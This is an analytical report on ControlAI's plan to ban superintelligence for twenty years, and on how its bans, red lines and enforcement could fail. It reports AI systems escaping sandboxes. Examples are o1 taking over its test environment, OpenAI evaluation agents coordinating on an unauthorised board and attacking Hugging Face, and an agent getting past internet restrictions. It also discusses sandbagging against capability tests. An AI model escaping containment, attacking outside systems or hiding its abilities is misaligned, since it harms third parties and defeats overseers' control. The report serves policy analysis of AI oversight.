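# What ControlAI's A Narrow Path Says Should Happen If Its Plan to Prohibit Superintelligence Fails

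## What A Narrow Path proposes and how its three phases are ordered

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least twenty years. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. ControlAI, a campaign group that works mainly in Britain and the United States, published the plan in early October 2024. It has three phases. First, governments pass national laws against the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Second, they build international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under competition. Third, researchers develop the science of building powerful AI that people can control. Each phase would take a great deal of political effort, and it seems unlikely that every part would go as planned.

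ControlAI was founded in 2023, according to Built In's *ControlAI*, a profile on a jobs site. ControlAI's *About Us* page describes a nonprofit that drafts bills, seeks media coverage and tries to influence policymakers, with Andrea Miotti as founder and chief executive. The *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) gives a team of fewer than 15 people, who had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. ControlAI cannot carry out any of the plan's main measures itself. It can only persuade legislatures, regulators and diplomats to act, so much of the risk of failure lies with people who did not help write the plan.

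*A Narrow Path*, whose lead author was Miotti, assumes that AI poses a risk of human extinction. The summary that ControlAI posted online on 7 October 2024 (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) calls for a response that "actually solves the problem for at least 20 years" and leads to a stable world. It adds that countries should coordinate this response, because one country imposing it on the rest would create dangers of its own. A single powerful state that stopped everyone else by threats or force would therefore not have succeeded by this standard, even if it met the twenty-year requirement. The summary presents the plan as a best attempt, subject to revision, and says that nobody has a full solution.

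ControlAI doesn't use the word superintelligence entirely consistently. The plan's introduction describes it as AI that companies believe will surpass the collective capabilities of all humans. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview about the plan, Miotti set a lower bar, describing it as AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and in many cases smarter than all humans combined. The rule ControlAI wants regulators to apply uses this lower bar. starship006 (2024), a blogger who reviewed the plan the week it appeared, lists among the plan's conditions a cap that keeps AI systems from reaching superhuman level at general tasks. A system slightly better than people at general work would already break the rule, which exists to prevent the disaster of a system that outclasses all of humanity. Regulators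 would have to react in the time between the two, and nobody knows how long that would be.

Miotti argues for prohibiting superintelligence rather than regulating it because nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers. Some companies openly aim to build such a system, yet they can't predict before training what a new model will be able to do, and they measure it poorly afterwards. The main technique for making today's models behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers people like. Miotti compares it to training an animal one doesn't understand with treats and a stick, and says it gives no assurance about what the system will do in a new environment. Even if one company solved the problem, its competitors could still release something uncontrolled. He concludes that extinction is the default outcome and that no country or company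 would gain by getting there first. This conclusion is the controversial part of the argument, and Miotti grants that some people are sceptical of it. Someone who expects control to turn out fairly easy will probably think the plan gives up too much, and the summary won't change their mind, since it starts by assuming that the risk is real. The plan also restricts somewhat less than the word "prohibition" may suggest, because ControlAI wants other AI development to continue. Miotti expects that AI short of superintelligence would still automate most labour at current rates.

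A ban needs a limit that regulators can observe. There is no direct measure of intelligence, so much of the plan relies on computing power instead. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A compute threshold is a FLOP level at which a legal duty or a ban begins. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from its later Direct Institutional Plan, would require developers to get a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP in total. It also sets a threshold for speed, requiring a licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. A data centre running at exactly that speed would need a little over three years to reach the training threshold.

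Miotti called computing power the best available proxy for a model's ability, but gave the Future of Life Institute examples of where it misleads. When developers learned to balance model size against training data more efficiently, they got much better models from the same amount of computation. OpenAI's o1 improved its answers by using more computation while responding to users, after training, which a limit on training computation doesn't cover. He therefore wants several kinds of rule, so that another prohibition may still cover a model that the threshold misses.

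### The three phases

In Phase 0, called Safety, A Narrow Path calls on individual countries to pass laws and set up new institutions immediately, so that nobody builds superintelligence for twenty years. Miotti has described the number as a "forcing function" that makes planners check their own measures. The laws should achieve four conditions: no AI systems that improve other AI systems, no AI systems that can break out of the environment in which their developers run them, no "unbounded" AI, and the cap on general intelligence. ControlAI's later brief defines unbounded AI as a system for which nobody can offer a safety case, a documented argument that it won't use specified dangerous capabilities. A licensing regime for training, computing capacity and applications is meant to let regulators enforce these conditions.

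Phase 1, Stability, moves to the international level. States act together through new institutions to address rivalry between countries and rogue development by governments or private groups. The aim is a lasting system of international oversight. Miotti adds that it should benefit everyone who takes part, presumably because states tend to leave arrangements that don't. His interviewer objected that institutions with the power to stop anyone on Earth from building something would amount to authoritarian control. Miotti answered that people already accept that nobody may build nuclear or biological weapons in a back garden, and that few of them regard this as tyranny. The comparison is fair in principle but less helpful in practice, because the computing equipment that trains a dangerous model also has many ordinary uses.

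In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers would develop a theory of intelligence, a science of measuring it (metrology), and engineering methods that make AI systems safe by design. Miotti compares the present to the time before thermometers, when people could tell hot from cold but had no scale. With a scale for intelligence, developers could predict what a system would be able to do before they built it. The intended result is what ControlAI calls transformative AI under human control, a tool that brings large economic and scientific gains. Miotti said explicitly in the interview that this does not mean superintelligence. The summary is vaguer about who acts in this phase than in the other two. It assigns Phase 0 to countries and Phase 1 to international institutions, but for Phase 2 it says only that "humanity" can turn to the foundations.

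Prevention comes first because the later phases would be pointless if someone built superintelligence next year. An international system comes second because national bans would probably erode if rival countries kept going. The science comes last because it could take decades and needs the time that the first two phases provide. The phases are less separate than their numbering implies, though. Phase 0 is supposed to ensure that no one anywhere builds superintelligence, but national laws bind only the people and companies within a country's reach. Unless every capable country legislates at about the same time, Phase 0 can't do this without some of the international cooperation that belongs to Phase 1.

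### The condition "with correct execution"

Miotti and colleagues make the results of Phases 0 and 1 conditional on "correct execution". If carried out correctly, the Phase 0 measures "should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years", and the Phase 1 measures should produce an oversight system that does not collapse over time. The description of Phase 2 doesn't repeat the phrase, but it begins with rogue superintelligence already prevented and a stable international system in place, so the same condition applies.

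Some of this is just the way people write summaries, but Miotti gave a more substantial defence when explaining why the plan contains a number of years. Setting a number makes the planner ask whether superintelligence would really stay unbuilt for that long with every measure in place. He likened this to working through a mathematical proof. On that reading, the proof assumes correct execution and concludes that twenty safe years would follow. This seems like a good discipline, and vaguer proposals avoid it. But such an argument only tries to show that the complete set of measures would be enough. Governments are more likely to adopt part of the set, late and with exceptions, and the argument doesn't show how much safety that would provide.

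The condition also obscures differences between ways the plan could fail. A country might never pass the law, or might pass it and then fund the regulator so badly that nobody inspects the data centres. In either case execution was poor, and the promise doesn't apply. Alternatively, every regulator might do exactly what ControlAI asks and a laboratory might still reach superintelligence, because training methods had improved so much that a run below every threshold was enough. The measures themselves would then be inadequate and the promise false. These cases could be hard to tell apart afterwards, since a defender of the plan could blame almost any breakdown on poor execution. The summary doesn't name anyone to judge whether execution is correct or indicate how far it could slip before the twenty years were in doubt, so any answers have to come from the individual measures.

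### What counts as a provision for failure

In this report, a *failure provision* is anything A Narrow Path says should happen after one of its measures has failed. An *enforcement measure* is one kind of failure provision, a penalty or order meant to restore a rule that someone has broken. A *fallback* is another kind, a different arrangement that replaces a measure nobody can restore. A *dependency* exists between two phases when the later one can work only if the earlier one has succeeded.

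An inspector finds a crack in a dam above a town and orders the owner to repair it, with a fine for each week of delay. The order is an enforcement measure, and if it works the dam goes on as before. If the outlet gates jam during a storm and the engineers can't free them, the water rises until it reaches the spillway, a channel that carries the excess safely past the wall. The spillway is a fallback, because it does the gates' job by another route. If the wall itself starts to give way, the town turns to its evacuation plan, a much worse fallback because it abandons the houses to save the people in them. The power station at the foot of the dam has a dependency on the wall, because it can't run without the reservoir, however well it is managed. The inspector's routine visits show when a failure provision is needed, but they aren't one themselves.

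ControlAI says its plan will work if it is followed. That may well be correct, but the people affected would still want to know what the fallback is if the plan fails.

The same distinctions suggest four questions about each measure in *A Narrow Path*, namely what could fail, who would notice, what response the plan proposes, and whether that response would restore the measure or replace it with something else. A penalty alone doesn't answer the last question. For example, ControlAI's brief on national regulators proposes that a developer who breaks one of the prohibitions could lose its licences, have its AI systems deleted by the regulator and face prosecution. Whether these serious penalties would restore the rule depends on the circumstances, including whether the regulator acts in time and whether the deleted system was the only copy.

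ControlAI probably thinks no plan could deal with the arrival of superintelligence itself. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that if anyone develops superintelligence now "it's game over", and on that view nothing could be done afterward, so the lack of a plan for that case may be deliberate. But when an earlier failure occurs, such as a laboratory ignoring its licence or a government leaving an agreement, superintelligence may still be some way off, and there would be time to try something else if someone had planned it beforehand.

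## The twenty-year prohibition and what follows if it ends early or runs out

Each country would enact the twenty-year prohibition through its own law. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's campaign that followed *A Narrow Path*, lists "banning the deliberate development of superintelligence" among the measures that countries can adopt immediately, and ControlAI has written draft bills for Britain and the United States. A ban on deliberate development arguably would not cover a company that trains a larger general model for commercial reasons and ends up with superintelligence by accident. ControlAI therefore also wants to prohibit particular dangerous capabilities, which could cover the accidental case.

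It isn't obvious what the twenty years represents. If it were a legal term, the ban would lapse at the end unless legislatures voted to renew it. If it were a target, the law would stay in force, and planners would use the figure only to know how much time they needed to secure. It could also be an estimate of how long the measures would work, in which case the law might remain on the books after it stopped having much effect.

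Miotti mostly treats the twenty-year figure as a target. He told the Future of Life Institute that the goal was to prevent superintelligence for "at least 20 years", and he agreed with his interviewer that nobody should build it while the problems of understanding and aligning it remain unsolved. On this view twenty years is a minimum and a round figure to rally around. The plan's summary also uses the number as an estimate, promising that the Phase 0 measures would hold for that long if executed correctly. It doesn't mention an expiry date.

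Miotti bases the twenty-year length partly on a forecast that superintelligence could arrive within three to fifteen years. The lower figure roughly follows Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the upper one allows for progress from building ever larger models to slow down while other improvements continue. But Miotti puts more weight on how long the work would take. Governments are slow, and new international institutions and a new science take years to set up. People also tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. He thinks a fast effort could finish in less than twenty years but still wants the margin, and he says people who know how long institutions take to build tend to worry that twenty years is too short.

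These are good reasons to want twenty years, but they don't show that a ban could last that long. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, supports restraining AI development. In an essay on the subject, he says a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and potentially for a good while longer. He doubts it could do so for decades, because too many actors could build the technology, new political leaders could pull their countries out, and it is very hard to check whether another country is doing forbidden research.

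### If someone breaks the ban in secret

To guard against secret cheating, Miotti would limit the total computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. A developer who wanted to exceed the training limit would then have to smuggle in more chips, and would still need a certain number of years to finish. Miotti compares this to nuclear breakout time, which is arms-control experts' estimate of how long a country would need to build a bomb once it decided to. Other countries could use that time to notice the breach and impose sanctions. Spreading the work across many smaller sites would be inefficient, because chips exchange data much more slowly over long distances.

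Breakout time shrinks as training methods improve. Carlsmith cites Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a leader who had paused in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. The data centre described earlier would take a little over three years to reach ControlAI's training threshold, but after two years of progress at this rate, it could produce an equally capable model in under five months.

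Progress would probably be slower than this during a ban, because researchers need large numbers of chips to test new methods, and the plan would also forbid using AI to speed up the research. But it would have to be far slower for a fixed limit to last two decades. Carlsmith suggests making the limits stricter over time, which would mean lowering compute thresholds repeatedly and affecting more ordinary users each time.

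Miotti also proposed that regulators compare AI systems with human remote workers on the same tasks. A system that did better would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little computation its developer had used. This seems like a sensible check on companies that operate in the open, but it wouldn't do much about a secret project, because regulators can only test systems they know about.

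Miotti cites the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that bans can work, since countries have rarely used such weapons despite some defections. Carlsmith points out that the convention had no effective means of verification, and that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years anyway. Both are right about the history, but the Soviet case is the more worrying precedent. The world survived that large, secret breach, but if Miotti is right that building superintelligence now would mean "game over", one successful breach of a ban on superintelligence would defeat it.

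### If governments give up the ban early

A government could also abandon the ban openly. starship006 thought the plan's safety conditions would be fairly costly and the measures needed to meet them fairly unpopular. The rule against AI systems improving other AI systems would probably meet the most resistance, because it would interrupt normal work at the leading companies. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work. A twenty-year ban would also have to last through five American presidential terms. If it worked, voters would notice its drawbacks every year, perhaps without ever seeing that it had prevented a disaster.

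Phase 1 is supposed to prevent this kind of collapse, but preventive measures are not a plan for what to do once the ban has gone. When the Future of Life Institute asked how the United States and China could agree, Miotti said that the alternative to cooperation was war, because one country would have to force the others to stop. He added that "forcing a nuclear power is quite tricky" and that countries should try cooperation first. War could in theory replace a failed agreement, but it is a terrible fallback and contradicts the summary's requirement that countries coordinate their response.

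*Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025) recommends ways to strengthen the plan in A Narrow Path, but acknowledges that following them "still won't guarantee" twenty years without superintelligence. The paper was an entry in an event that Apart Research held to find weaknesses in A Narrow Path.

The twenty-year target is demanding. If the ban has the same chance, *h*, of collapsing each year, it survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, two years with probability (1 − *h*)², and twenty years with probability (1 − *h*)^20.

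| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of lasting twenty years | Average number of full years gained, out of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 19.0 |
| 2% | 67% | 16.3 |
| 5% | 36% | 12.2 |
| 10% | 12% | 7.9 |

These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. A 2% yearly risk gives the ban a one in three chance of failing within twenty years. For a 90% chance of success, the yearly risk has to be about 0.5%. Separate dangers add up. If a secret breach and a political collapse each had an independent 2% chance of ending the ban in any given year, it would have only a 45% chance of lasting twenty years.

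A constant rate is a simplification. The first years might be the most dangerous, while the institutions are new and some countries haven't joined. The later years might be worse, because better training methods would make cheating easier. Carlsmith worries that governments unable to verify each other's research will assume rivals are continuing it in secret, and could therefore leave early or never sign up. The order of the safer and riskier years doesn't change the chance of reaching year twenty, but it does change how much time people get if the ban fails. If the worst risks come late, the ban would gain more time than the table shows.

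### If year twenty arrives too soon

If the ban holds for the full twenty years but researchers still don't know how to control superintelligence, Miotti thinks the ban should continue, because building superintelligence would be too dangerous until they do. The summary contains no procedure for renewing the ban and no test for lifting it. This may not matter much in national law, since a statute without an expiry date stays in force until someone repeals it, but it could matter a lot politically. The plan's headline promise is twenty years, so opponents could easily present year twenty as the date the restrictions were always supposed to end.

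An expiry date would also have advantages. Carlsmith lists sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers unless governments renew them, among the ways to keep an international AI regime from becoming entrenched and abusing its position. But the ban could collapse each time it came up for renewal.

It's also unclear whether ControlAI expects anyone to lift the ban. Superintelligence isn't among the goals of Phase 2. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that if researchers could measure intelligence, regulators could find the level at which it becomes superintelligence and set the limit some way below it, as engineers do with the load on a bridge. In that case the ban would be permanent, and the science would only make it more accurate. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that it isn't really an option anyway, because any restraint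 will be too imperfect to last forever. I find the second claim more persuasive, and if it's true, the ban will end eventually and it would be better to plan how.

Other proposals set a condition for ending the prohibition instead of a date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would end the prohibition when development could proceed safely. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. Such conditions keep a prohibition from expiring before the science is ready.

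The condition could also be too strict. Carlsmith argues that waiting is harmful too, because people die and other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, remain possible in the meantime. He puts the existential risk from sources other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year and the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and assumes for the sake of argument that safe superintelligence would remove both. Another year of delay is then worth it if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He expects the early years of a pause to meet that threshold easily, since researchers would make the easiest discoveries first, but he is much less sure about later decades. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive today and concluded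 that a few years of delay might be justified but generally not a decade or more.

Someone would also have to judge whether the condition had been met. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's safety case in confidence, as aviation authorities do with aircraft designs. Carlsmith expects this to be far harder internationally, because the United States wouldn't show its most valuable methods to a body that employed Chinese officials, and China would presumably object to American officials in the same way. Any secrets that leaked could also help illegal projects catch up. An agreed rule for lifting the ban might therefore go unused because no government trusted the people applying it.

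### Whether a failed ban would make things worse

One objection to temporary bans would apply even if everyone kept the rules until the last day. Chip makers would keep improving their products during the ban, and researchers would keep finding better methods. When the ban ended, developers could use all of this at once, and AI might advance in a sudden jump. People call this stored-up potential an overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the worry with an imaginary five-year worldwide ban, after which developers could immediately train systems with far more computing power than before. Society would then have less time to react to each new system than if progress had been steady.

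*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that restricting training compute leads to faster progress later only if someone suddenly reverses or evades the policy and progress can then catch up with where it would otherwise have been. A secret breach, an early political collapse or a badly managed expiry in year twenty would meet the first condition. The second is less certain, because a gap of many years in experience with large systems might take a long time to make up, even with plenty of chips available.

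A Narrow Path may be more exposed to overhang than a complete halt to AI development. ControlAI wants most AI work to continue, so companies would presumably keep buying chips and building data centres throughout the ban. Limits on each data centre would prevent companies from concentrating the chips in one place, but wouldn't necessarily limit the total number. If the ban collapsed, companies would have to connect many sites or build bigger ones, which would take time, though probably much less than making the chips from scratch. Better methods could arrive even faster. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, ten years of research would reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of more than 30,000.

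One reply is to limit the chips too. The essay *We're not ready* describes a pause that would cover more capable AI, the production of hardware for large training runs, and research into better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would likewise track chips and restrict research. These limits would leave developers with much less hardware and research to exploit when the ban ended. They would also cost far more, because the same chips run the ordinary AI services that ControlAI wants to keep. More businesses would then have reason to campaign for repeal, which could make the ban more likely to collapse, even though a collapse would be less dangerous.

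The objection has only modest historical support. The LessWrong post reports a search for comparable jumps in other technologies, which found none that clearly fit. Discussion of the post turned up partial exceptions in land speed records and in the United States Navy between the world wars, but neither seems very close to AI. This is some evidence that overhangs are rare, but not strong evidence, because governments have seldom stopped a commercially valuable technology worldwide and then allowed it again.

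A better reply is that a ban needn't end suddenly. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers make progress until the pause collapses and the race resumes as before. He would prefer a system with safety standards for each new level of capability and regulators who can adjust them if illegal projects start catching up. Under such a system, governments that saw a ban weakening could let the safest developers move forward in steps. A Narrow Path's licensing regime provides some of what this would require, but regulators could ease the ban gradually only if they were able to grant licences above the old limit.

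The time gained also has value in itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay "gives society more time to prepare" and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. He and his co-author Thomas Larsen want to slow development so that it takes many years, perhaps a decade. Carlsmith similarly thinks the first few years of a pause would be the most valuable for AI safety research. On this view, a twenty-year ban that collapsed in year eight would still have done a lot of good.

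I think this is mostly right, provided people use the time for safety research. If that research advanced quickly during an eight-year ban, the world would probably be in a better position when the ban ended, even if AI capabilities then jumped. If governments spent those years arguing about enforcement, developers would have better chips and methods, but nobody would know much more about how to control what they built.

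## Phase 0 red lines on AI capabilities and what happens when one is crossed

*A Narrow Path* backs up its ban on superintelligence with four red lines, one for each of its safety conditions. These are capabilities or practices that the plan forbids in AI systems of any size.

ControlAI proposes the same penalties for all four red lines, but Miotti described more specific responses in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. Some breaches would be much easier to notice than others, and penalties could undo only some of them.

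### AIs that improve other AIs

Miotti says the other limits depend on this one. If companies can use AI systems to improve AI systems, a limit on what models can do may last only until one model helps build a better one. The improvements might also come faster than people could follow, known as an intelligence explosion.

ControlAI's brief on national regulators says that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", and it singles out systems whose code people didn't write themselves. Taken literally, this broad rule could cover a lot of ordinary software, since programmers use automated tools to test and tune almost everything. In the plan itself, Miotti and his co-authors narrowed the rule with a term they coined, "found systems".

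The developers of a language model write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model a little at a time until its answers improve. Nobody chooses the final numbers or can tell from them what the model will do, whereas a programmer who writes a tax calculator decides each step it takes. Miotti calls such a model a found system because mathematical optimisation finds it, and he says developers grow these systems more than they design them.

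The ban applies when one found system improves another. People may still train models, because the training program is handwritten. Without that exception the rule would outlaw machine learning. Handwritten code may also optimise other handwritten code. Miotti said the policy doesn't cover using AI to design chips either, although better chips eventually lead to better models. He said the rule should, for example, prevent GPT-4 from helping considerably to develop GPT-5. An AI that transcribes a meeting about GPT-5 would be fine.

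Most real cases fall between an AI producing a transcript and GPT-4 building its successor. The plan's test is whether an AI has "a major role" in researching or developing ways to improve AIs. Correcting typos or writing trivial functions wouldn't count, but a language model optimising its own parameters would.

The blogger who reviewed the plan in its first week thought this line was too vague to work. If an engineer asked an AI assistant for a function that searches for the best training settings, the blogger would call that trivial, but a regulator might not. Programmers also often let an assistant draft code they could have written themselves more slowly, and it isn't clear how much time the assistant must save before its role becomes major. AI companies would push for the loosest possible reading because the rule restricts their main work. The blogger expected the ban to end up either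 too strict for any government to adopt or too weak to be useful.

The blogger also doubted that the rule was needed, because it is controversial whether an accidental intelligence explosion is likely, and other measures might be better at stopping malicious developers. The blogger thought a version of the plan with the other three conditions, and more rules that take effect only when danger appears, would be less burdensome.

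Miotti and colleagues replied under their online summary that the definition of found systems made the rule much less burdensome, because it would apply to "a very small subset of all AI activities" and leave most harmless software alone. The blogger asked whether the definition didn't cover nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, in which case the rule would still be fairly onerous.

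The blogger seems to be right about this. Found systems may be a small share of all software, but they include the ones AI companies most want to use. The reply also doesn't address the original complaint, because the definition settles which systems the rule covers, while the dispute was about how much help they may give. In the interview, Miotti answered that complaint by saying that companies should have protocols and train their staff, and that courts could decide the edge cases. Courts do this for many laws, but they are slow, and AI companies' working methods have changed a lot in the two years since the interview.

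According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This doesn't prove that Claude plays a major role in improving AI, because some of the code probably has little to do with training models, much of it may be routine, and a person may have decided what each piece was for.

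Anthropic published stronger evidence in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate is fairly rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But it would be hard to argue that a system leading research has only a minor role in it. If the estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic has crossed the plan's line, and the line's vagueness matters less than it did in 2024. The blogger's other worry, that companies would find the rule intolerable, now looks better founded.

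There are still grounds for saying that companies haven't crossed this line. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his Stanford PhD dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, told Der Spiegel (2026) that algorithmic self-improvement still depends on humans, because people decide which part of the code an AI should improve and the AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. This human involvement might matter legally. David Wood, who chaired a webinar on the plan, listed its Phase 0 policies on his blog dw2 in November 2024, and his heading for this one refers to AIs that improve other AIs "at machine speed". A company could argue that work under human supervision goes at human speed. That defence would be weak if the supervisors mostly approved what the AI proposed, and the regulator would have to find out whether they did.

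Regulators would probably find this red line the hardest to police. A commenter on the plan's summary thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres doesn't easily stop progress in algorithms. Inspectors can count chips, but AI-written code runs on them the same way as human-written code. Most of the evidence for 2026 comes from Anthropic's voluntary statements. If the practice became illegal, companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing such figures, and regulators would need access to internal records of how engineers use their models.

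They would also need to agree on what to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to develop thresholds and response procedures, notes that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It expects self-improvement to build up through many gains in models, tools and the ways developers connect them, so there might be no single event that counts as the breach.

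The penalties could stop companies from using one AI model to improve another, but they wouldn't undo the progress already made. Even if a company lost its licence and the improved model were deleted, engineers who remembered the method could rebuild it.

### AIs that can break out of their environment

AI companies test and run their models inside computing environments, often called sandboxes, that limit what the models can reach. Miotti wants to prohibit models that can get out, for much the same reason that he wants to prohibit AIs from improving AIs. Every other safeguard depends on the model staying where its developers put it.

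Under ControlAI's rule, AI systems must not "be able to" escape, so a developer could break the rule without any escape having happened. They also must not have access to outside systems or networks, even with permission, if the regulator thinks the extent of the access is unsafe. This matters because companies increasingly give AI agents access to email, files and the internet on purpose. An agent that did damage through a connection its developer had approved wouldn't have escaped, but the regulator could still treat the connection as a breach.

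Whether a model can escape depends on both the model and its environment. The same model might escape a carelessly built sandbox but not a good one. In the interview, Miotti put the burden of proof on the company, which he said should build its environment so that the model can't break out. If the company finds that a model can escape, it should remove or constrain that ability, and if it can't, the model "shouldn't be around".

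Miotti's example was OpenAI's o1 model. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, given a faulty computer security exercise, had taken control of the software layer around it and started a new version that it could solve. The model never left the server. People disagreed about whether this was a breakout, and Miotti concluded that outside inspectors should decide such cases under clear rules, since the company has an interest in the answer. In theory companies don't want their models to escape, but he pointed out that giving a model more freedom can make it more useful in the short term. He therefore favours binding rules and sees a strong case for making developers liable as well.

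The incidents of 2026 were much less ambiguous. OpenAI concluded that, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the evaluation. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

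The plan depends on companies knowing what their systems are doing, so it is worrying that the victim raised the alarm before the developer did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, and then moved to contain them. A regulator waiting for the developer's report would have heard nothing for at least nine days after the attack began, and a less capable victim might not have noticed the attack at all.

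At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in evaluations dating back to April. It described the evaluations as misconfigured, which puts much of the blame on the test environment, but that wouldn't be a defence under ControlAI's rule because the developer is also responsible for the environment.

OpenAI's response gives some idea of how Miotti's sequence might go. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. These were substantial voluntary steps, but OpenAI had tried to constrain its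 models after July, and one got out again within about ten weeks.

Miotti's rule is that a model nobody can constrain shouldn't exist. He didn't say how many repairs may fail before a regulator concludes that repair is impossible, and a company can nearly always suggest another. To make the rule work, a regulator would probably have to set that number in advance. Otherwise the developer would respond to each escape with a new sandbox and keep the model.

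Answering questions after the webinar, Wood was more cautious about relying on better sandboxes. He said that dangerous material has leaked many times from supposedly secure biological laboratories, and that some AIs might find psychological or physical ways out of any confinement. He would rather forbid certain experiments until it is clear that they are safe. Researchers would lose the chance to learn from those experiments, but the Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation, so testing dangerous abilities has risks too.

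### Unbounded AIs

ControlAI calls an AI unbounded if there is no safety case for it. In nuclear power and aviation, engineers calculate how a design could fail and what its margin of safety is before they build it. Miotti wants AI developers to be able to do something similar, and to state what a system can and can't do before they deploy it.

Ruling out dangerous capabilities is fairly easy for narrow systems. A model that looks for cancer in medical images, was trained only on such images and can't run code is very unlikely to hack anything. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is far more powerful, but its developers can still be confident that it will produce only protein structures. General models are harder to assess, and Miotti said developers can still be discovering what a model can do a year after they finish testing it.

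Miotti's interviewer suggested that "unbounded" might just mean "general". Miotti disagreed, because a developer needs to rule out only the capabilities that regulators worry about, such as help with making biological weapons or information about nuclear ones. He would let the company choose the method. It could show that the model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model hadn't worked any out from the rest of what it learned. Better tools for examining the inside of a model might also let a company rule out these capabilities. He doubts that anyone could set such bounds on a full superintelligence.

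A regulator that knows a developer exists can easily find out whether a safety case is missing by asking for it. A safety case that is wrong is a harder problem. A model could pass its review and go into millions of products before anyone discovered that it could do something its developer had ruled out. By ControlAI's definition the model would then be unbounded, because the argument for its safety no longer held, and the regulator's shutdown powers would apply. Shutdown might not restore the rule, because a regulator can switch off a model that runs only on its developer's computers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

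The timing of the safety case causes another problem. ControlAI's brief would forbid companies to develop or deploy a system without a safety case, but Miotti himself complains that developers don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. A regulator who applied the rule strictly to training would therefore have to refuse nearly every new general model. A more lenient regulator could accept a plan to test the model during training and stop training if it showed signs of a dangerous capability. This seems more workable, but developers could create the dangerous capability before anyone found it, and the other red lines may then be the only remaining safeguards.

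### The limit on general intelligence

The last red line in ControlAI's brief is that AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks. It would apply if a model broke none of the other rules but was still becoming too capable.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by US politicians Sanders and Casar, sets a lower line than ControlAI does. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban an AI that exactly equalled people at general work, which ControlAI's wording would allow. The clause about easy modification is also useful, because without it a developer might keep a model just below the limit and improve it later with little extra work.

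To apply either limit, a regulator would have to rely on the proxies described earlier, computing power and comparisons with human workers. Tests tend to go out of date quickly. Anthropic reports that AI models' scores on a benchmark of real software repairs rose from low single digits to near the top in two years. On a test of reproducing published research results, models went from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can't measure further improvement. A regulator would need a supply of harder tests, and experts to compare against, for as long as the ban lasted.

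Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Apart Research contest entry that found weaknesses in the plan raised this problem, according to a reviewer's comment preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. The entry also criticised the plan's rules on capabilities as technically unsound and its definitions as vague, and found too little planning for rare, extreme events. These are the conclusions of one contest entry, but sandbagging is a particularly serious problem for this red line, because a model that could hide its ability would be most likely to pass the test when it was most important that it fail.

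### Adopting the red lines after companies have crossed them

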